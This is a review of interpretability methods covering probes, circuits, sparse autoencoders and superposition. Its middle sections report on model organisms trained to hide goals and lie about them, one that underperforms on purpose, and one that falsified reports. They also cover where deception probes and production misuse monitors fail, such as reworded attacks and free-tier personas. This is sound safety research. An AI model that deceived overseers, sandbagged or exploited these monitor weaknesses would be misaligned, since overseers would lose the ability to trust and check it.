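# Where and why interpretability methods lose precision on neural networks

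## What does an interpretability method claim, and how can the claim be imprecise?

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network represents internally and how it computes its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's parameters, often billions of numbers that nobody can read as a program. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies these internals directly, rather than only inputs and outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the branch's methods into two approaches. One takes the network apart and tries to find out what each part does. The other starts from a human concept and looks for the part that corresponds to it. Both produce claims about the network, such as "this activation encodes past tense". How much such a claim commits the researcher to depends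 on how the network works and what the researcher did to the network.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, the length is 768. Each token position then has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the network reads from this vector and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions. If h stands for the residual stream as it enters the layer, then

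h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

with a rescaling step, layer normalisation, left out. It follows that the vector leaving the last layer equals the original token vector plus everything that any component has written along the way. From the final vector the network computes a probability for each possible next token.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where the W's are learned matrices, the b's are learned offsets and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number on its own. The numbers that come out of σ are the activations of the layer's neurons. (More generally, an activation is any number or vector that the network computes internally for a given input.)

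Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more weight the head gives to the second position. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights and writes a transformed version of the result into the residual stream. It therefore uses queries and keys to determine where information comes from, and values to determine what is moved.

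The additive form lets researchers talk about one component's contribution and subtract it. But later components compute from the running sum, so removing one contribution also changes theirs.

Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual neurons and heads mostly do not have one job each: many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, heads have the same problem, and whole layers are too coarse. Researchers have therefore turned to directions in activation space, which are particular combinations of many neurons or of many entries of the residual stream. They hope that a direction carries a feature, which in the plainest sense is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French".

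Papers define "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure that both predicts a concept and causally matters to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it as a subspace and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. Saying "the network has a feature for legal text" therefore makes a causal claim under the first definition but almost no claim under the second.

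### Probes, circuits and dictionaries

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a named property from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. The early probing paper *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) uses the tense of a sentence's main verb as one such property. The researcher runs sentences of known tense through the network, trains the classifier on the resulting activations and tests it on new sentences. If the classifier succeeds, researchers usually report that "this activation encodes past tense".

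A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by intervening on the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average over many inputs, to see how the output changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. The best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, concerns how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". A researcher can run this prompt, run a second prompt with other names, copy one attention head's output from the first run into the second, and measure how far the prediction moves towards "Mary". This tests whether the head is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching from the altered prompt into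 the original tests whether the behaviour needs the head. After repeating the procedure over many heads, researchers identify a small set with large effects and claim that "these heads copy the name".

Dictionary methods need no property named in advance. The standard one, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network trained to rebuild an activation h out of a few entries from a large learned list of directions:

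z = σ(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Here z is much longer than h but almost all of its entries are zero, and the columns of D are the directions. Training minimises the squared error between h and its reconstruction ĥ while penalising or limiting the activity of z. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. A researcher collects the passages on which a latent is most active, finds contracts and court rulings, and writes "this latent fires on legal text". A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation by predicting an MLP's output from the MLP's input, which provides a sparse, more readable substitute for the layer.

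### A ladder of claims

The three quoted sentences sound alike but rest on very different evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on six levels, which the table applies to past tense.

| Level | The claim | What would support it for past tense |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry information about the feature | Some decoder predicts tense better than a guess that ignores the activations |
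| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature within a stated error | A linear probe reads tense accurately on new sentences |
| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction, up to order, sign and scale | A match with a known direction, or a uniqueness proof whose conditions hold |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | The model still produces the right tenses when it runs on the reconstruction |
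| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing or adding the direction alters verbs, by way of the components named |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions that it was not fitted to | Correct forecasts of what new edits do to tense, inside the network and in its output |

Shi and colleagues say that the levels do not form a strict chain of implications. A probe can read a value perfectly, which satisfies level 2, while many different sets of directions remain compatible with the data, so level 3 is not met. A substitute layer can preserve the output, which satisfies level 4, but use a different computation, so level 6 is not met. By their account, a probe alone supports level 1 or 2, a dictionary is meant to support level 3, a transcoder is meant to support level 4, and any causal claim requires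 an intervention.

Research on tense shows how a claim moves up the levels of evidence. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained tense probes on two models of seven and eight billion parameters. The best probe on each model reached an F1 score of 1.0, which means no misses and no false alarms. This is about as good as level 2 evidence gets, but it is little help in judging whether the models use that information, because *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes read tense about equally well from networks whether or not their training task required it.

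Klerings and colleagues next tested whether the direction for a tense has a causal effect. They added the target tense's direction to the residual stream at every generation step, then ran the resulting text through the unmodified model and probed its tense. When the model was free to write any sentence, the best settings gave intact text in the target tense 94% of the time on one model and 96% on the other. When the prompt contained examples of a pattern to follow, the best result was 73%. Adding the direction therefore changes the output at a layer and strength chosen by search, though the size of the effect depends on the task. These results don't show whether the model uses that direction when it picks a tense unaided, since an added vector can change the output through a route that the ordinary computation never takes. Klerings and colleagues nevertheless suggest in the abstract that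 models "encode tense and aspect in structurally organized, human-like ways".

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) is a clearer example of the same problem. It probed 25 models and could read inflection, such as past tense or plural, at nearly every layer. It also edited activations, for instance by adding the average difference between "-ing" forms and "-ed" forms to the activation for "jumped". The main measure of success was whether the paper's own linear classifier then favoured "-ing" for the edited word, not whether the model's output changed. A linear classifier trained on such activations tends to change its prediction when an activation is moved along the difference between the class averages, so most of this is still level 2 evidence, although the paper presents it as causal control. Even by this generous measure, models that sharply compress their middle layers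 were harder to steer there, although probe accuracy stayed high.

Joshi and colleagues estimated how common such gaps are. They used a coarser ladder with three rungs, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association (tense correlates with the activation), intervention (changing the activation changes the output on average) and counterfactual (for this very prompt, a different activation would have given a different output). Of 185 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% were worded at a higher rung than their method could support. Circuit papers had the highest rate and applied work the lowest. Language models annotated the claims, with only moderate agreement among them, and the figure drops to 47% under a stricter coding that excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The count also depends heavily on the verb "encodes", which the scheme puts on the top rung but many researchers use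 to mean "is decodable from". It therefore measures how the wording could mislead readers, and Joshi and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

Better wording would not fix every imprecise claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that "validation is not identification". A high score shows the effect of an intervention, but attributing that effect to one particular mechanism requires further assumptions. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, patching must not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric must reflect the property of interest. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication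 details, so it is weak evidence of what the methods sections leave out.

### Four kinds of error

An explanation loses precision when it departs from what the network represents or computes, for example by reporting something that is not there. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated single coordinates of the language model BERT, 82% of the sets that most strongly activated random directions, and 14% of the sets picked at random.

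Explanations can also omit something that is in the network. One latent in a dictionary for the model Gemma-2-2B seems to detect words beginning with S, and does so fairly well, but it doesn't activate on "short", because a latent specific to that word activates in its place. Explanations can also divide the network into the wrong units. For example, a dictionary for GPT-2 small spreads a single two-valued property of the name-copying prompts over at least ten latents, each active on a small and seemingly arbitrary group of prompts.

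The remaining error is to choose one explanation when several fit, which is a failure of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues consider an encoder r and a decoder q that together reconstruct the activations well. If any invertible transformation is inserted after r and undone just before q, the reconstruction stays exactly the same, but every internal coordinate changes its meaning. Preferring sparse coordinates narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee that only one explanation remains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats non-identifiability as the common structure beneath interpretability's failures, though it describes this link as only a conceptual analogy so far. The silent latent doesn't fit this view neatly, because the right and wrong dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well but the sparsity penalty in the training objective favours the wrong one.

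Any of these errors can originate in the network's own structure, in the method or in the test, and the remedy depends on which. A 2024 study of a chess-playing transformer by Karvonen and colleagues, also in the review by Shi and colleagues, has examples of all three, which can be told apart because the true state of the board is known. Linear probes recovered the board with a score of 0.98, while the best dictionaries scored 0.85, so the dictionaries missed information that was present and easy to read. The probes also fell short on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on those same concepts, which suggests that the network represents them poorly. At a layer near the input, probes found little board information, but a dictionary still scored 0.52. The fault was in the test, because pieces that have not left their starting squares are easy to guess, and the score fell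 to 0.01 when those squares were masked. These cases are much harder to tell apart in an ordinary language model, because nobody has an equivalent of the known board state.

There are fairly few candidate causes, although existing lists of them only partly overlap. The causes in the network are superposition (more features than dimensions, stored along overlapping directions), computation spread over many components, features that are not single directions, and the routing of information by attention. The causes in the researcher's methods are probes that learn information the network doesn't use, dictionary-learning objectives that favor the wrong units, results that change with the training seed, and evaluation scores that a random network or a random direction can match.

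## When does a probe find information that the network does not use?

A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training finds the vector w and the offset b that best fit the labelled activations, and accuracy is the share of new activations that the probe labels correctly. High accuracy means some direction w separates the classes in data of this kind. But the score also depends on what the classifier can learn by itself and on how the researcher chose the examples. Neither training nor testing the probe involves the network's later layers, which would have to use the information.

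### Early tests on older models

The best-known experiments on this problem date from 2019 and 2020 and used models much smaller than today's. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn without help from the network. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech labels (singular noun, past-tense verb and so on). For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and using that label wherever the word occurred. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

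A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary labels. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the larger probe learned arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, its tagging accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered tagging accuracy by a tenth of a point.

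Control tasks have had a mixed reception since. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that they are unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has only one label, and the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed scoring a probe by how few bits are needed to transmit the labels given the activations, which directly penalises memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity ranked one type of probe last, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

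Researchers still use the idea, with controls fitted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position removes that shortcut. All 50 main probes still beat this control, by about 0.27 on average in AUROC. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

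A probe can pass such controls and still find information that is irrelevant to the network's task. The tense result mentioned earlier comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, which trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from a network trained on this data with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing gives 50%. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to a little over 60%, whether or not the training data varied in tense.

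In a synthetic version of the experiment in the same paper, the network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the letter c appeared in half the strings at random. A probe could detect the c well above chance, though less well when the network had a smaller hidden vector. A network with spare capacity apparently encodes details of its input that it does not use.

### Removing what the probe reads

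A more direct test of whether a network uses information is to delete it and see what the network can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activations to remove the probe's directions, trained another probe on the remainder, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label. BERT then had to predict words from what was left. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any removal, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy, which was high because the word itself was visible in the input.

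| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Word prediction afterwards | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

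The probe detects phrase starts accurately (the most common label accounts for 59% of cases), yet deleting that information does not hurt word prediction. Probe accuracy is similar for part of speech, but deleting that badly damages word prediction. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six properties are too few to establish much. The first row is close to uninformative, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much harm.

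*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) confirmed that the original removal method erased more than the target property. In two of its three cases, random removal hurt the model more than the original method did, while two newer methods erased the target with less damage to other information. This weakens the claims that BERT uses a property, but not the phrase result, because removing too much information would cause extra damage, and removing phrase boundaries caused none. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer used them by the layer that was edited.

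Recent work has repeated the test on modern models with more precise tools. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into latents. The latents with the most weight in the probe and those that most affected the model's answers overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating latents from the overlap flipped up to 27% of answers. Ablating the same number of latents flipped 6% of answers when the latents had high weight only in the probe, and 1% when they were chosen at random.

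*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces one cause of the mismatch between what a probe finds and what the network uses to how researchers fit regression probes, which predict a number by ordinary least squares. Along an axis where the activations have variance v and their covariance with the target is c, least squares assigns the weight c/v. Suppose one axis has v = 100 and c = 5, and another has v = 0.01 and c = 0.01. The weights are 0.05 and 1, so the probe points almost entirely along an axis where the activations barely vary. Ridge regression adds a penalty α, which changes the weight to c/(v + α). With α = 1, the weights become roughly 0.05 and 0.01, so the probe points mainly along the first axis.

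In *Pretty Linear Liars*, least-squares probes on a toy transformer and Llama-2-7B predicted well, but editing activations along their directions had no effect on the output. Editing along the directions of ridge probes did change the output, and these directions were close to those found by a method that optimises the intervention and ignores decodability. So some probes have no causal effect because of how they were fitted, and a ridge penalty is an easy fix. The fix still requires intervening on the network, because the paper chose the penalty by its causal effect rather than by the probe's accuracy.

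### Combinations that nobody trained

Mathematics also gives a reason to expect a lot of readable but unused information. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer with random, untrained weights whose input consists of m yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper proves that if the layer is wide enough, then with overwhelming probability every pairwise AND of the features (499,500 of them when m = 1,000) is linearly readable from its neurons. This means that for each pair there is a vector r such that r·a, where a is the list of neuron activations, is within a small error ε of 1 when both features are active and of 0 otherwise. The required width grows as 1/ε² times a power of log m.

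The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the weights are +1 or −1 and each neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For two features, k and l, we can split the neurons into a group where the features' weights have the same sign and a group where the signs differ. The probe computes the average output of the same-sign group minus the average output of the other group.

- If only k is active, half the neurons in each group output 1 and half output 0. The averages are equal and the probe gives 0.
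- If both are active, half the same-sign neurons output 2 and half output 0, for an average of 1. In the other group the two weights cancel and every neuron outputs 0. The probe gives 1.

Any other active features add noise, which averages out as the layer gets wider. Exclusive-or (one feature or the other but not both) then takes almost no extra computation, because it equals k + l − 2(k AND l), and a linear probe can compute that sum if it can read the features themselves. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain a 2024 observation by Marks that probes can read the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of concepts in language models.

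If a network has learned to represent "French" and "legal text", a probe for "French legal text" may succeed even if training never produced anything specific to the combination. The theorem covers only sparse yes-or-no features, and it describes how the width scales without giving a width for any actual model. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that networks trained on the AND task need not use the mechanism in such constructions. But a counterexample is enough to show that a probe's success in reading a combination doesn't prove that the network learned it.

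### Truth and deception on new data

Lying is arguably a combination of this kind. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines it as making a statement while believing it to be false, so a probe might detect "asserts it" and "believes otherwise" together even if the model has no separate representation of lying. Whatever the explanation, probes for truth and deception often work on data similar to their training data but lose accuracy in other settings. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early case in which a truth probe misclassified negated versions of its own training statements.

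The standard method for training a deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They instructed a model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, supplied the same factual sentence as its reply in both cases, and trained a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

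Natarajan and colleagues tried this recipe on Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince others of a lie, and 0.374 on a set of known facts that the model misstates under pressure. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of layer accounted for 2.7%. The best single wording raised the average only to 0.721. Picking the best wording separately for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is inflated because the selection used the test results.

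*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested deception probes that may have mostly learned to detect an instruction to deceive. The probes were close to perfect on held-out training data and reached 0.992 on one new dataset, but no more than 0.706 on a role-playing dataset. In the training data and the first new dataset, honest and deceptive examples contain the same replies and differ only in their instructions. In the role-playing data, whether a reply counts as deceptive depends on what it contains.

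Good transfer between topics doesn't rule out that kind of shortcut. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about capital cities detected lies about science and history perfectly. But each topic had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed one template, so the probe may have been responding to the template.

A failed probe also does not show that the information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews a case in which a change of writing style reduced the accuracy of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance, and training the probes on varied styles restored almost perfect detection. The near-perfect probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on each dataset also suggest that a probe can fail when the information is present.

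The important case for safety is a model that lies because of its training, but natural examples with known answers are scarce. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 "model organisms", models they trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. They checked that each one mentioned the behaviour in its private reasoning, as evidence that the denial was a lie and not a reflex. When a prompt requested the lies, the detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained liars, they fell to between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the selection favoured organisms whose reasoning made their beliefs clear.

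The best evidence on the other side comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Performance on new settings was still improving when the data ran out. The probes detected agents pursuing a hidden side task with an AUROC of up to 0.987. The paper also tested them on eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, slightly above 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. Narrow training data therefore explains a good part of the earlier failures. But a much simpler baseline did equally well on these organisms. The baseline was to ask each model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying. The median AUROC was 0.913, against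 0.908 for the most flexible probe.

One model organism promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. When an enterprise customer asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When a free-tier user asked, it caught only 2% of them, so an audit limited to the free tier would have missed almost all of the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free-tier users the model takes on a persona that in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal.

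AUROC also makes detectors look better than they are in use, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from Gemini, the model that had falsified the reports, so whatever the probe detected was present in the text.

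### Probes in deployed systems

A monitor's output only has to correlate with the target behaviour in the traffic it monitors, so the monitor can rely on information that the network does not use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors add useful signal to a larger set of auditing tools, from a "strong hope", that they support confident claims about what a model believes. They judge the strong hope to be well out of reach for current methods. Most of the results above count much more against the strong hope than against the weak one. Whether the network uses the information still matters indirectly, because a by-product of the training examples may stop tracking the behaviour when conditions change.

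*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest, which applies a linear probe to every token and averages the scores, missed 13.69% of short harmful prompts and 99.13% of long ones. Prompts in the long-context tests ran to around 900,000 tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of that length would carry about 1/9,000 of the weight in the average.

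Taking a maximum instead of an average avoids the dilution but can cause false positives. A linear probe that took the highest value of a running average missed only 1.73% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 8.58% of short attacks and 3.03% of long ones, with false-positive rates of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and 1.23% on long ones. Training directly on long prompts also worked but took 22 times the resources. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had reworded to disguise them.

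Probes are attractive despite these limitations because they add almost no computation, since the monitored model already computes the activations. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same task, but Flash cost more than 10,000 times as much. Sending Flash only the roughly 8% of prompts with uncertain probe results gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. These findings informed the misuse probes that Google put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

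Anthropic arrived at a similar design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% that an earlier system refused, and used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier.

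*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and notes that latents from sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method, don't consistently outperform simple linear baselines on probing tasks. In these tasks, the researcher can name the concept in advance and has labelled examples of it.

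## How does superposition blur features, and do trained networks really use it?

Researchers proposed superposition, the packing of more features than dimensions into a layer, to explain polysemantic neurons, and it is the main reason why they train dictionaries instead of studying neurons directly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out the standard mathematical model in *Toy Models of Superposition*. An input has d features with values f₁ to f_d, most of which are zero at any one time. Feature i has a direction wᵢ in a space of m dimensions, where m is smaller than d, and the hidden vector is the weighted sum

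h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Suppose every direction has length 1, and we try to read feature i by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ. The result is

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The sum on the right is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ. A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some directions must overlap when d exceeds m.

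### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

A linear readout estimates f₁ as ah + b. With the best a and b, the share of variance it explains is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Each feature has variance p(1−p), h has twice that variance, and the covariance between f₁ and h is p(1−p). The squared correlation is therefore 1/2 for any p, and the same holds for f₂, so making the features rarer doesn't increase the share of variance a linear readout explains.

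A ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU readout estimates f₁ as max(h, 0) and f₂ as max(−h, 0), which is exactly right when at most one feature is active. When both are active they cancel, h is 0, and the readout misses both. This happens with probability p², so the share of variance explained is

1 − p²/(p(1−p)) = 1 − p/(1−p)

which is 89% for p = 0.1 and 99% for p = 0.01.

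The calculation also shows why training might favour sharing. A network that stored f₁ perfectly and always guessed 0 for f₂ would have an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension gives an expected squared error of 2p². At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

Three features in a plane can have directions 120° apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU removes the negative ones. But if all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, so h is the same as when no feature is active, and no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

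For any set of unit directions, the total squared overlap has a lower bound:

Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

With d = 100 and m = 50, the bound is 100 × 50/50 = 100. The dot products form a 100-by-100 table whose diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to 100. At most 50 of them are nonzero because the directions lie in 50 dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. That sum is smallest when 50 eigenvalues equal 2, which gives 50 × 4 = 200. Subtracting the diagonal's 100 leaves 100 for the off-diagonal entries.

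Averaged over the 9,900 ordered pairs, this gives a squared overlap of about 0.01, or a typical overlap of 0.1. If five other features are active at strength 1 with random signs, the interference in a reading has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which a threshold can mostly remove. If all 99 others are active, the standard deviation is about 1, as large as the signal.

### What counts as recoverable

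A linear readout can use directions other than wᵢ. For uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, the best readout directions lower the minimum total error from d(d − m)/m to d − m, or from 100 to 50 in the example. That is still half of the total variance, the same fraction as in the one-dimensional case.

Whether h "contains" a feature depends on the decoder we allow. Shi and colleagues use a definition that reflects this, in which features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder recovers each to within a stated error. They also compare the widths that different decoders need. One linear map that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features consistent with h needs only about k log(d/k), if the directions are suitable. With ten times as many active features,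 the linear map needs roughly a hundred times the width and the search needs roughly ten times.

This is another reason a failed linear probe doesn't show that information is missing. It also raises a doubt about the more powerful decoders. The next layer of a network applies only a matrix and a simple nonlinearity to h, so it can't run a search. A feature that only a search could recover may therefore be present in h but useless to the network.

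The bounds describe what is possible, but training may do something else. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce sparse features through a narrow layer, varying how rare the features were and how much each one counted in the training loss. Some features got their own dimension, others shared dimensions, and the rest were not represented. Those that shared often formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. In a comment published with the report, Tom McGrath calculated that when two features in one dimension are both important and often active, their weights can both end up near 0.71, so that the network stores only their sum, as a merged feature.

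### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, which takes many more dimensions. If the number of features active at once is fixed, the number of features that m dimensions can store grows exponentially with m. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, showed that the number of features a network can compute grows only about as fast as m².

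Adler and Shavit derive this limit by counting bits. Suppose we must be able to make a network output any d′ ANDs of pairs of input features, in any order, by setting its parameters. There are d′! orders, so specifying one takes about d′ log d′ bits. A fixed number of m-by-m layers has on the order of m² parameters, and if each holds a few bits, then m² must be at least on the order of d′ log d′. Ignoring constant factors, a network of width 1,000 can compute at most about 100,000 features. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit, with a width of order √d′ log d′, for inputs with at most two active features.

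The construction by Hänni and colleagues, described earlier for random layers, uses less width than this limit, but the limit applies to a different task. Their construction makes every pairwise AND of d features readable with a width that grows only as √d (times logarithms), even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. There are about d²/2 such ANDs, so the width is of order d′^{1/4}, well below √d′. Adler and Shavit require a design that can deliver any requested selection in any order. Hänni and colleagues produce one fixed collection, all the pairs at once, which takes far fewer bits to specify.

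These theorems have little bearing on networks of practical size. When the inputs are not in superposition, Hänni and colleagues' bound grows as the eighth power of log d, which for a million features is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ before any constant factors. The designs also depend on carefully chosen weights, which gradient training is not guaranteed to find.

Three papers in the same review tried to establish whether trained networks use superposition. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(fᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features, which can be positive or negative. It had a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50. They took this as evidence that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

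Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation. The network also had a fixed random embedding and a residual connection, and working through the algebra showed that the target was really

y = ReLU(f) + Mf

where M is a matrix that mixes the features linearly, left over from embedding directions that were not quite perpendicular. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. It stayed away even when they took a network trained with the mixing term and continued its training without one. The directions that the network had learned also lay mostly in the 50 strongest dimensions of M. Each curve in this work comes from a single training run, and Bhagat and colleagues do not have a complete account of what the network does, but the original advantage clearly depended on the mixing term.

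Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss. Under squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the rest. When the loss used a higher power of the error, from 2.5 to 8, the network spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features. Higher powers favor several small errors over one large one. For example, one error of size 1 and four errors of size 1/2 add the same amount to the loss under squared error, but under a fourth power the four small errors together add only a quarter as much as the large one.

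The network trained with the fourth power learned a shared code in which each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. In every pair tested, copying one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons changed the network's top output to the other feature. A simplified version of the weights, described by three numbers, came within a factor of 1.13 of the trained loss. The outputs were too weak, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, so the code works only approximately.

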